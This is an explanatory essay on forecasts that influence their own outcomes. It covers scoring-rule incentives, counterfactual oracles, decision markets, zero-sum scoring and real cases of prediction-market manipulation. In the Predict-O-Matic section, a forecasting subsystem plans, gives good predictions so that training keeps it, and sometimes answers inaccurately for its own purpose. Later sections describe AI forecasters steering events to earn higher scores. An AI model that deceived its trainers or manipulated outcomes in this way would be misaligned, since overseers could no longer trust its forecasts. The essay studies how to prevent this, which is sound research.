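A search engine that takes clicks as evidence of relevance has the same problem as the bank. Moving a page up the list brings it more clicks, which then seem to justify the move. The search engine's power is at least as large as the effect of a result's position on clicks, as long as one person's results don't affect another person's clicks.

### What a stable model has shown

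A stable model agrees with the data that its own use produced. The bank can check this from its own loans, and in practice it doesn't need a separate check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual procedure, which is to keep retraining until the updates are smaller than a chosen limit. In the example from Miller and colleagues, the updates keep shrinking as the bank approaches its worst model.

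To find out whether another model would do better, the bank can run an experiment like the one with the browser extension. It assigns applicants at random to the current model or a rival, then measures each model's loss on the borrowers assigned to it. If the treatment of one borrower doesn't affect another, this estimates the performative risk of both models. The bank in the example would have learned after one round that the original model had a loss of 0.70 and its replacement 0.81.

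## A forecaster paid by a scoring rule for an event it can influence

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a forecasting system whose makers reward it only for accuracy. The story belongs to *Partial Agency* (2019), his series of essays on the concept of agency. The characters argue about what such a system would do, and *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* picks out four distinct failures from their arguments:

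- The system's answers can make themselves true. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise.
- It can push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. One character keeps thinking of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, because a world like that would produce few prediction errors.
- If the system works like a market, anyone who can cause a surprise has a reason to bet on it first. The story mentions flooding the streets with jelly beans and running one's own company into the ground.
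- Part of the system may begin to plan. It supplies enough good predictions for the training process to keep it, and sometimes gives a less accurate answer for another purpose.

Rewarding accuracy could produce a dull world or a chaotic one, depending on what the reward measures. A forecaster who earns more when her total error is smaller does best if events are easy for anyone to predict. A trader earns money only by knowing more than the current price reflects, so he does best if events surprise everyone else.

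Demski later wrote that he was very uncertain about all of this. But the incentive to favor predictable events follows from the arithmetic of scoring rules and doesn't depend on the story.

### A false forecast that earns the most

Suppose a newsletter prints one forecaster's probability p that Harbour Bank will fail this year. Depositors read it, and the chance of failure becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.4p.

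An accurate forecast must satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.2 and p is one third. No other forecast is accurate.

The newsletter uses the squared-error score, so the forecaster's expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − 2p) + p².

Putting in the formula for q gives

(0.2 + 0.4p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

This is smallest when p is zero. The accurate forecast has an expected penalty of 0.222, while a forecast of zero has one of 0.2, although the bank then fails 20% of the time. Splitting the penalty into its two usual terms shows where the gain comes from:

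| Forecast p | Actual chance q | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

In this case the false forecast helps the bank. But if the chance of failure were 0.4 + 0.4p, the accurate forecast would be two thirds. The forecaster would do best by announcing 100%, and the bank would then have an 80% chance of failing.

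The same calculation works for any straight-line reaction with a slope a below one half. The best-paid forecast is (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times as far from 50% as the accurate one, capped at 0% and 100%. Here the factor is 3, which moves the forecast from one third to exactly zero. With a slope of 0.1, the factor is only 1.125, so the forecaster would announce 31.3% when the actual chance was 33.1%. The optimal credit model exaggerated its predictions by the same factor of (1 − a)/(1 − 2a).

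When several forecasts would each be accurate if made, the damage can be greater. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a bank run would each be accurate, and the 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected penalty of 0.09. But the forecaster is paid most for forecasting 100%, which has an expected penalty of only 0.054 because the chance of a run is then 94.6%.

### Other scoring rules

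Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in general. For any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, they constructed a way for the event's probabilities to depend on the forecast such that this forecast is the only accurate one but another earns more.

Their construction starts with a world in which every forecast makes itself exactly accurate. These forecasts don't all earn the same, so some other forecast earns more than the chosen one. We then pull the outcome very slightly towards the chosen forecast. Now only the chosen forecast is accurate, but the expected payments have barely changed, so the other one still earns more.

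Such cases are also typical. For a reaction drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-paid forecast has zero probability of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome completely. The Harbour Bank example shows why. Lowering the forecast from 33.3% to 32.3% adds only about 0.00004 to the inaccuracy term, because small errors become tiny when squared, but takes about 0.00135 off the unpredictability term. A small departure from the truth therefore raises the forecaster's payment unless the forecast has no effect on the event at that point or the payment for accurate forecasts is flat there, as it is at 50% under the squared-error score.

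The error has a limit, however. Suppose that changing the forecast by one point never changes the chance of the event by more than a points. For a yes-or-no event and the squared-error score, the bound of Oesterheld and colleagues then becomes

|p − q| ≤ a × |p − ½|.

If a is below 1, the best-paid forecast is also within a/(1 − a) × |p − ½| of the accurate one. The Harbour Bank example reaches both limits. The forecast of zero is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the actual chance and (0.4/0.6) × 0.5 = 1/3 from the accurate forecast.

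A reader who knows a can apply the first bound after seeing the forecast. If a = 0.4, a forecast of 45% can be wrong by up to 2 percentage points and a forecast of 5% by up to 18.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, leads to a smaller error in this example. A forecaster who announces 0% risks an infinite penalty, so she goes no lower than about 18%, when the actual chance is about 27%, an error of nine percentage points instead of twenty.

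### Two outcomes and three

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can make the error as small as one likes. They use exponential payments. One version pays

e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p),

where y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and K is a number that the designer picks. With a straight-line reaction of slope a, the best-paid forecast is a/K above the actual chance, unless it runs into 100%. If K is 40, the Harbour Bank forecaster announces 35% and the bank fails with probability 34%.

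But the stakes grow impractically fast as the forecast rises. The payments for a failure and a survival differ by e^(Kp), so if the difference is one cent when the forecast is 10%, it is about $790 billion when the forecast is 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They expect that a program trained on such a rule might predict much worse near one half than near two thirds, because errors near one half would hardly affect its score.

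The exponential rule also favours high forecasts over low ones. In the newspaper example, a large K would lead the forecaster to announce close to 90%, and so to bring on the run. Reversing the rule to favour low forecasts would lead her to announce close to 10%. Whoever designs the payment therefore chooses, perhaps without noticing, between the accurate forecasts.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. When the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

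A rough picture, which is not their proof, suggests why. With two outcomes, all possible forecasts lie on a line, and the exponential rule works by making the payment for accurate forecasts rise ever more steeply along it. With three outcomes, the forecasts fill a triangle, and those that would earn the same if accurate form contours, like those on a map. A forecaster can move her report along a contour while the world's reaction moves the actual probabilities uphill, towards better-paid outcomes. Making the payments rise more steeply increases both the penalty for this and the gain by the same factor. Only sharply bent contours would make the move unprofitable, and contours can't bend sharply everywhere in a triangle.

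Oesterheld and colleagues calculated which forecasts would score best in simple artificial settings, mainly under the squared-error score, to see how large the errors might be. For events with two outcomes and a probability that changed linearly with the forecast, their bounds on the error were exact up to a slope of one half. Above that slope, the largest errors shrank, because forecasts can't go beyond 0% or 100% and the event's probability follows the forecast more closely as the slope approaches 1.

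For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reactions, and the calculation finished in time for 948 of them. The average error was 0.10 and the median was 0.076, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. Overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven gives an error of about 0.10. The error correlated only weakly with the strength of the influence (0.31). The position of the accurate forecast mattered slightly more, and errors tended to be larger when it was further from equal odds.

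These figures depend on how the researchers generated the reactions. On average, a change in the forecast could move the outcomes by more than half the size of that change, which is a lot of influence for most forecasters.

### Whether a forecaster would look for the gain

So far the forecaster has compared possible forecasts by what each would earn after people reacted to it. Many learning methods don't make this comparison. For example, repeatedly replacing the newsletter's forecast with the latest observed frequency would bring the forecast to one third.

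Oesterheld and colleagues show that training can lead to forecasts that are accurate once their influence on the event is counted, if it treats the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. In their model of a prediction market, the price ends up close to such a forecast when every trader is small. Neither method searches for the accurate forecast with the best score, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

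In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists several ways an AI system might steer outcomes even if nobody trained it to. It might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers might compare several deployed models and keep the one that scores best, which favours models that happen to make events predictable. Or a model might learn from old records to aim for accuracy, and keep doing so when its forecasts can affect events. It is an open question how likely any of these is, but removing the reward for steering would help with all of them.

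### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, a forecaster that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism, in which a subsystem occasionally hides the answer from the users and only the hidden answers earn a score.

Suppose the newsletter withholds one forecast in a hundred, chosen by lot after the forecaster has submitted it, and pays her only for those. If nobody reads the forecast, Harbour Bank has a 30% chance of failing. Her expected penalty is then

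0.01 × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.21].

The depositors' reaction no longer appears in the formula, so her best report is 30%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram in which nothing that happens in the actual world affects the reward.

This also removes the choice among fixed points. A forecast that nobody reads can't start a bank run, so the run has a single probability, and only one forecast is best.

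This approach leaves the newsletter's readers without some forecasts, perhaps when they need them most. The newsletter also learns slowly, since 10,000 forecasts yield only about 100 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* introduces a version that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users receive every answer. But nobody observes the imagined world, so the answers are only as good as the system's model of it.

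A more basic objection is that the forecast doesn't describe the world its readers live in. For Harbour Bank the difference is small, because the chance of failure is 32% after the newsletter publishes 30%, but for an epidemic it can be very large. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. Far fewer cases occurred, but the forecast helped prompt the international response that limited the outbreak. A counterfactual oracle could issue such a warning without being penalized when people heeded it, and the same rule would have spared Jonah his penalty. However, an official deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs to know how many cases there will be after the response.

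The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. A forecast that depositors read in March may change the bank's condition in April, when the newsletter might withhold and score another forecast. If the forecaster cares about her total over the year, she again has a reason to use her forecasts to influence the bank.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. This leaves less room for manipulation, but a one-word answer could still start a bank run.

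### Forecasts for each possible decision

Conditional forecasts, which solved the problem in the epidemic example, are another possible solution. But somebody has to reward the forecaster, and the authorities can take only one decision, so nobody can check her forecasts for the others.

Suppose a regulator must choose between two rescue plans. Harbour Bank would survive with probability 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B, and one expert knows both figures. The regulator will adopt whichever plan she rates higher, and will pay her by the logarithmic score. If she is honest, he adopts plan A and her expected score is

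ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If she rates plan A at 20% and plan B at its true 25%, he adopts plan B, and her expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The forecaster earns more by halving the bank's chance of survival, because plan B's result is easier to predict and nobody tests her false forecast for plan A.

The figures come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010), which Hudson retells. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single expert if the decision maker always takes the best-rated action. A symmetric rule pays the same if the outcomes swap names, so it can't favour the bank's survival over its failure. The regulator could give up symmetry, let the expert choose the plan and pay her by how good the result is. But he would then have to value every possible result in advance, which is often hard.

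### Choosing at random

In a decision market, many people make such forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it as a set of conditional markets combined with a rule for turning the markets' forecasts into a decision. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Yiling Chen and co-authors proved in 2011 that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if the decision is random and every action has some chance of being taken.

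The standard way to use the randomness is to divide each score by the probability of the decision maker's action. If the regulator adopts the better-rated plan 99% of the time and the other plan 1%, he multiplies the score by 100 whenever he adopts the less likely plan. On average, the forecast for each plan then counts exactly once, whichever plan he favours. If the expert rates plan A at 20% instead of 50%, her expected score for that plan falls from −0.69 to −0.92, and steering him to plan B no longer offsets that loss. She doesn't need to know his exact rule when she reports, as long as she trusts him to give every plan some chance of being adopted.

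To earn that trust, he must sometimes adopt a plan he believes is worse. With these figures, this lowers the bank's chance of survival by only a quarter of a percentage point, but it makes the payments extreme. If he adopts plan B, which is rare, and the bank survives, an expert who honestly gave survival under that plan a 25% chance receives 100 × ln 0.25, or about −139. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities also expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses.

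Hudson objects that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, however small its probability. A regulator who has promised to close every bank in the country if a million-sided die lands on 1 will probably roll again rather than close them. Training a machine-learning system with very small probabilities also requires very large amounts of data.

Explicit randomness may be avoidable. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* considers a setting in which people report at the same time, without seeing the reports against which they will be judged. Each person is therefore uncertain about the decision, even though a fixed rule determines it from the reports. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty serves the same purpose as a random choice.

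Random choice removes the reward for steering the regulator. It also removes the choice among fixed points, but only if forecasts affect the bank solely through his decision. If depositors also see that the market gives plan A a 50% chance, they may react, and plan A's chance of success then depends on the forecast again.

### Forecasters who compete

Hudson avoids the random choice by using at least two forecasters. Each receives her own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the resulting scores always add up to zero.

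Suppose two experts rate the rescue plans, and each is paid her ordinary score minus her rival's. For each plan, the regulator believes the more favourable forecast, and he adopts the plan that looks best. If both experts falsely rate plan A at 20%, he adopts plan B. Plan B's predictable result raises both ordinary scores equally, so each expert ends up with zero. Either expert can do better by telling the truth about plan A. The regulator then adopts plan A, and she expects an ordinary score of −0.69 against her rival's −0.92, a gain of 0.22.

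Exaggeration fails too. If one expert claims that plan B has a 90% chance, the regulator adopts the plan, and the expert expects to lose about 1.19 to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium of this contest, the regulator adopts the best plan and all the experts are honest about it. They have no reason to lie about the other plans, though their predictions for those plans need not be exactly right. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

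Conditional forecasts work only if the decision maker describes the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but doesn't say what he will order. A forecaster could predict that he won't enjoy his meal, and so lead him to order something cheap. A more detailed list of actions reduces this influence. Repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other keeps the work manageable, since 1,000 actions need only about ten comparisons.

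Hudson tested the idea on a neural network in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training, whose signal included the forecasts' effect on the decision, made the network more accurate about the actions the simulated decision maker chose. But its accuracy across all actions rose early and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving.

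In another experiment, zero-sum training reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. It worked about as well as leaving the forecast's effect on the decision out of the training signal when the two competing forecasts were identical, and it worked faster and better when they differed slightly. A developer who can leave that effect out therefore gains little from making identical copies compete.

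The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which Hudson names as the main gap in the theory. Suppose the regulator averages the two experts' forecasts for each plan, a rule that Hudson proves also works when the experts are equally informed. Both know that plan A has a 50% chance. Only the first knows that plan B has a 25% chance, and the second honestly puts it at 40%. If both are honest, the regulator adopts plan A and each expert scores zero. If the first expert instead rates plan A at 10%, its average falls to 30%, below plan B's 32.5%. The regulator then adopts plan B, and the first expert expects to gain 0.05 from her better knowledge of it, so honesty by both is not an equilibrium. In Hudson's simulation, slight differences between forecasts did not lead to this kind of dishonesty, even when the decision maker used averages, but those differences came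 from random noise within one network.

Competition can also help when there is no decision to condition on, although Hudson's theorems don't cover this case. Suppose the newsletter asks three forecasters about Harbour Bank and prints their average, and the chance of failure is again 0.2 plus 0.4 times the printed number. Two of them say one third. If the other forecaster says zero, the chance of failure drops to 28.9%. That makes the result more predictable, but all three benefit equally, so the gain cancels out when their scores are compared. Her expected error is larger, so she expects to score about 0.08 less than the others, and her best reply is to say one third as well.

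However, the contest does not determine which fixed point the forecasters reach. If three forecasters compete in this way over the newspaper's bank run, they are in equilibrium if they all say 10%, all say 60%, or all say 90%. In each case, every forecaster scores zero. The depositors' savings depend on which number the forecasters expect each other to say.

Subtracting the rivals' scores also brings back the incentive that Demski's story attributes to markets. A forecaster now gains by knowing something the others don't, and if she can secretly cause the bank to fail, she knows about the failure before anyone else.

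## Traders who can bring about the event they bet on

A software company opens a market on whether its new payroll system will be ready by 30 June. The traders are the company's staff, because they know the most about the project, but they can also speed it up or slow it down.

### When acting pays

Suppose a tester holds 2,000 shares that pay $1 each if the system is late. The chance of lateness is 40%. If she reports a serious bug a week after finding it, the chance rises to 55%, and the expected value of her shares rises by 2,000 × 0.15 = $300. For a trader who cares only about expected profit, acting pays if

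shares held × change in probability > cost of acting.

The downsides for her include the effort and the risk of losing her job. They don't include the company's loss, so she may delay the report for $300 even if missing the deadline costs the company $200,000. What she paid for the shares doesn't matter either, because she has already spent that money.

Concentrated holdings are the most dangerous. If ten testers each hold 200 of these shares, any one of them gains only $30 from delaying the report. If delaying it costs that tester $100, none of them would do it alone, although together they would gain $300.

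The company could limit everyone to 100 shares, which would cut the gain from the delay to $15. But the limit would also reduce the reward for information. Someone who knows that the chance of lateness is 40% when shares cost 30 cents could expect to make only $10.

### Optimists and pessimists on one project

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market in which every trader can affect the project they are betting on. The traders begin with different opinions, receive private information and dislike risk. Each chooses how many shares to hold and how hard to push the project towards success or failure. Pushing costs the same in either direction, and each further push costs more than the last.

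A push multiplies the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a push multiplies the odds by 1.5, a trader's estimate of the chance of success rises from 50% to 60%, or from 10% to about 14%.

In equilibrium, traders who are more optimistic than the market buy success shares and push the project forward. Pessimists bet on failure and hold it back. Let π be a trader's final estimate of the chance of success, p the price and A her aversion to risk. Measure a push m by the logarithm of the number by which it multiplies the odds. She pushes until the cost of a little more equals its benefit, which happens when

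c′(m) = (π − p)/A,

where c′(m) is the cost per unit of a small further push.

Suppose the only traders are a designer, who ends up thinking the chance of success is 50%, and a tester, who thinks it is 10%. If both have A = 0.01 per dollar, the price is 25 cents, and each holds a net position of about 110 shares, on opposite sides. If a push of m costs 50m² dollars, the results are:

| Trader | Push m | Effect on the odds | Cost |
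|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | +0.25 | up 28% | $3.13 |
| Tester | −0.15 | down 14% | $1.13 |
| Together | +0.10 | up 11% | $4.25 |

Without the pushes, the price would have been 23.2 cents. The designer could have produced the net effect alone for 50 cents, so the two of them waste $3.75 working against each other.

The designer pushes harder because her estimate is closer to 50%, where a given change in the odds changes the probability most. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, when the two traders are equally risk-averse, the net effect of their pushes is to raise the chance of success if the price is below 50 cents and lower it if the price is above. The pushes never move the price past 50 cents. A project that was likely to finish on time therefore becomes somewhat less likely to.

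The price in this model still works as a probability. It starts from a weighted average of the traders' initial opinions and combines all their private information with the effects of all their efforts to influence the outcome. A price of 25 cents therefore already includes the designer's extra work and the tester's delays, so a manager would be wrong to read it as the staff's neutral assessment of the project.

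This result depends on a particular form of risk aversion, under which a trader's wealth doesn't affect how much she bets. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect other forms to bias the price. They also assume that traders take the price as given, which rules out price manipulation in the model but is less plausible when only a few staff trade.

### Two voters who can rig the result

In a very small market, traders may cooperate instead of working against each other. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analyses a game in which two people trade on a result that they also decide. The game fits an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings students would give their instructors.

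Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of an instructor, and each will vote "up" or "down". The result v is the share of "up" votes, which can be 0, ½ or 1. Before voting, they can trade with an automated market maker, whose price starts at 50%. Alice trades first. Bob might not trade, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

The market maker pays each trader for improving the price. With the squared-error score and a scale of $100, moving the price from r to s earns

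$100 × [(v − r)² − (v − s)²].

If Alice raises the price, she earns more from a higher result, so she votes "up" whatever she thinks of the instructor. Bob can infer her vote from the price. If he trades, he knows the result once he has chosen his own vote, and he can move the price to exactly that number.

Suppose Alice has moved the price to 70%. If Bob votes "up", the result is 1 and he earns $9 for moving the price from 70% to 100%. If he votes "down", the result is ½ and he earns $4. He is indifferent at a price of 75%, and at 80% the two payments are reversed, so he votes "down".

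Alice therefore sets the price at 75% if she expects Bob to trade and thinks he probably likes the instructor. Bob moves it to 100%, and both vote "up". She earns $18.75 and he earns $6.25. Their combined earnings are the most the market maker can lose. If she thinks he probably dislikes the instructor, she sets the price at 25%, and both vote "down". In either case, the final price matches the outcome exactly, but Bob's private opinion has had no effect on it.

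If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice does better by forecasting his honest vote. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the instructor, she switches to an honest forecast only when his chance of trading falls below about 4.6%. At 2%, she sets the price at 86.75%, the result she expects. An observer who knows how the two students' opinions are related can then often work out her private opinion from the price, even if her vote doesn't match that opinion.

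The price after Alice's trade is thus informative only when Bob will probably stay out of the market. If she expects him to trade and he doesn't, the market closes at 25% or 75%, a price set by the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, these two prices become 20% and 80%, and Alice gets about 68% of the joint profit instead of 75%.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014), an earlier version of the analysis, presents the two-player game as a way to study the worst case. When many people decide the result, each has less to gain from changing a vote. Adding honest voters who don't trade can also make the market more informative. In one such case, Alice still chooses an uninformative price, but whether Bob goes along with her depends on his private opinion and so reveals it.

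### Payment rules that never reward harm

The payroll company might try to remove forecasters' incentive for sabotage by changing how it pays them. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a payment rule principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to harm the principal, the organization that pays her. They characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property.

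For a yes-or-no event, the definition requires the payment to be at least as high when the good outcome happens as when the bad one does, whatever the forecast was. The squared-error score does not meet this requirement. Suppose it pays $100 minus $100 times the squared error. A tester who gives the project a 20% chance of finishing on time receives $36 if the project is on time and $96 if it is late.

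The company can fix this by adding a $100 bonus for finishing on time. She now receives $136 for success and $96 for lateness. She still does best by forecasting honestly, because the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast. No smaller bonus works for every forecast, since someone who forecasts 0% would, without a bonus, receive $100 for lateness and nothing for success.

With three or more outcomes, the condition also limits what the company can learn. Suppose the project is worth $100,000 to the company if it finishes on time, $60,000 if it finishes a week late and nothing if it is cancelled. A project that is certain to finish a week late then has the same average value, $60,000, as one with a 60% chance of finishing on time and a 40% chance of cancellation.

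If honest forecasts earned more under one prospect, a forecaster who could shift the probabilities freely would gain by moving the project towards that prospect, even if this made the project worth slightly less to the company. Honest forecasts must therefore earn the same under both prospects. She then loses nothing by reporting either one when the other is true, so the rule rewards her only for revealing the project's average value. Shi and colleagues also consider forecasters who can take only certain actions, which leads to a richer set of rules.

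The larger problem is that a principal-aligned mechanism can be expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, it costs the organization a multiple of what an ordinary mechanism would, and that this multiple grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

The market maker from Alice and Bob's game roughly shows why. It pays only for changes in the price, so its total loss is at most $25 however many people trade. But a tester who moves the price of success from 70% to 20% gains $45 if the project is late and loses $55 if it is on time. To remove her interest in delay, the company would have to promise her $100 if the project is on time. Adding this bonus to the score doesn't help, because the bonus cancels out when the market maker subtracts one score from another. If any of 50 employees might make such a trade, the company may have to promise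 the bonus to all of them, at a cost of $5,000.

A similar condition applies when people predict how long their own work will take. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) requires that a worker's score never rise as her task takes longer. An ordinary squared-error penalty breaks this rule, because a worker who predicts ten days and finishes in eight gets the best score by withholding the finished work for two days.

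One score that meets the condition is 2tf − f² − 40t, where f is the forecast and t the actual time, both at most 20 days. The worker's best forecast is still the average time she expects, but hiding the work from day eight to day ten now lowers her score by 40 points. If a manager submits the forecast, the company must also make sure that the worker's and manager's combined score never rises with delay. Otherwise they could agree on a long forecast and slow the work to match it.

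These rules cover only the organization's own payments, so they don't help if an employee can bet on the same event at a public exchange.

### An earnings call and a Super Bowl

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that people had bet about $84,000 through Kalshi and Polymarket on which words would come up during the call. Futurism put the amounts at $80,242 on Kalshi and $3,912 on Polymarket.

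According to DL News, Armstrong openly said he wanted to get the words in before the call ended, and one bettor thanked him for the gift. On Kalshi, the prices for "Bitcoin" and "Web 3" jumped to just under 100%. Fortune (2025) covered the reaction on social media and asked whether market manipulation is funny.

A chief executive can say five words with very little effort, so even a small holding could satisfy the condition for acting. But the condition covers only the financial motive, and someone who reads out the words as a joke still decides the bets, whether or not they hold shares in them.

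On 7 February 2021, Yuri Andrade ran onto the field in the fourth quarter of the Super Bowl between Tampa Bay and Kansas City. The Associated Press' *Man charged with trespassing after run on Super Bowl field* reported that he was charged and released on $500 bail. Andrade then said in a radio interview that he had bet $50,000 that a fan would run onto the field, which is the best-known but least certain part of the story. Audacy's *Did Super Bowl streaker really win $375,000?* explains that he claimed odds that would have paid a profit of $7.50 for every dollar staked.

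There is no good evidence that Yuri Andrade won about $375,000 by betting on his own run onto the field at the Super Bowl. Snopes' *Did a Super Bowl ‘Streaker’ Win $374K on Prop Bet?* (2021) found little support for the claim, and a sportsbook spokesperson quoted in Bleacher Report's *Super Bowl Streaker Yuri Andrade Claims He Won $375K* said no bookmaker would accept anything close to $50,000 on such a bet. Snopes also describes the run as a promotion for an adult website, so he had a reason to do it without any bet.

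The bookmaker's response is better established. Andrade had said that he and his friends placed many bets with Bovada, an online sportsbook. Bovada told Front Office Sports that it was voiding all streaker bets placed by people it had identified as knowing about his plan (*Offshore Sportsbook Voids Bets Linked to Super Bowl Streaker*).

A bettor can expect to gain less from bringing about an event if the bookmaker might void the bet. At the odds Andrade described, a $1,000 bet would bring a profit of $7,500 if he ran and the bookmaker paid. If the bookmaker has a 60% chance of discovering the plan and returning the stake, the expected profit falls to $3,000. It falls close to zero if the bettor describes his plan on the radio, because the bookmaker is then almost certain to discover it.

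### Correct rulings and disturbed forecasts

Both events were easy to judge, since Armstrong did say the words and a fan did run onto the field. A bribed clerk makes a false ruling, but a perfectly informed and honest judge would have ruled the same way in these two cases. Both cases violate the other assumption behind the scoring rules, that the bets do not affect whether the event happens.

The odds that Andrade quoted correspond to a probability of about 12%, ignoring the bookmaker's margin. That might be a good forecast when nobody has a stake in whether someone streaks, but it is too low when a person who has bet on a streaker plans to run onto the field himself.

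Traders can correct for interference once they expect it, but the price then reflects the chance of the event with the interference included. Suppose the words in a series of earnings-call markets trade at 30 cents each, and managers would normally say about 30% of them. If the chief executive starts reading out the whole list, every market resolves "yes" and the prices are far too low. After a few calls, traders learn to pay almost $1. The prices are well calibrated again, but an investor can't use them to learn which subjects the managers would have raised on their own.

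The payroll company has the same difficulty finding out how the project would have gone without a market. It could open markets on a randomly chosen half of its projects and compare how often the two halves finish on time. But if the true effect were only a rise from 23.2% to 25%, as in the example of the designer and the tester, the company would need roughly 9,000 projects in each half to detect it reliably. Ottaviani and Sørensen left measuring outcome manipulation in real companies to later work.

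## Prices, instruments, maps and reporters used to settle bets

Brian Armstrong and the Super Bowl streaker changed the events being bet on, but a bettor can win some bets by changing only the resolution source. The rules of these bets name a source, such as a price on an exchange or a shaded area on a map, and leave the judge almost nothing else to decide.

A trader who buys enough Bitcoin raises its price, so a ruling that the price rose is correct. But if she buys only to win a bet, and the price falls back seconds later, the ruling is weak evidence of what anyone thinks Bitcoin is worth.

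### Futures that settle in cash

The argument that such trades can be profitable goes back to Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*. A futures contract fixes a price now for a sale on a later date. If the seller has to deliver real goods, a manipulator can buy up the supply and overcharge sellers who need it. Cash settlement prevents this, because the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the last day. But Kumar and Seppi showed that a trader who knows nothing special about the goods can still profit by taking a futures position and then trading the goods to move the settlement price.

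Suppose a trader holds futures on 10,000 barrels of oil. Just before settlement she buys 1,000 barrels, which raises the price by 50 cents a barrel and earns her $5,000 on the futures. If the price then falls back, she loses at most $500 on the barrels she bought. She still profits because her futures position is ten times as large as her purchase.

In Kumar and Seppi's model, manipulators' profits shrink towards zero as more of them join in, but their trading still affects how easily everyone else can buy and sell.

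### Five minutes of Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a bet that fits this model closely. An "up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its starting price, and a "down" share pays $1 otherwise. A new round starts every five minutes, day and night. The prices come from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Until August 2026, the rules used one Chainlink reading at the start and one at the end of each round.

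Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied 16,073 rounds from the first eight weeks. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of every wallet, a user's pseudonymous trading account. They compared these records with trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's price is a good but imperfect stand-in for Chainlink's. In the rounds they could check, it matched the official result on whether the price rose or fell about 85% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches came when the price had barely moved.

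In a typical five-minute round, traders exchanged about 105,000 shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. To change the outcome of a Polymarket bet, a manipulator has to move the larger Binance market, but she only needs to push the price past its starting level at the end of the round.

### What a push costs and what it pays

As with the payroll company's tester, acting is profitable if the number of shares times the change in probability exceeds the cost. Suppose a trader holds 8,800 "up" shares, and Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left. She buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin, which raises its price by 0.06%. Because the price rises as she buys, she overpays by about 0.03% on average. If the price falls all the way back before she sells, she loses $510. Exchange fees of 0.02% each way add $680, for a total cost of $1,190.

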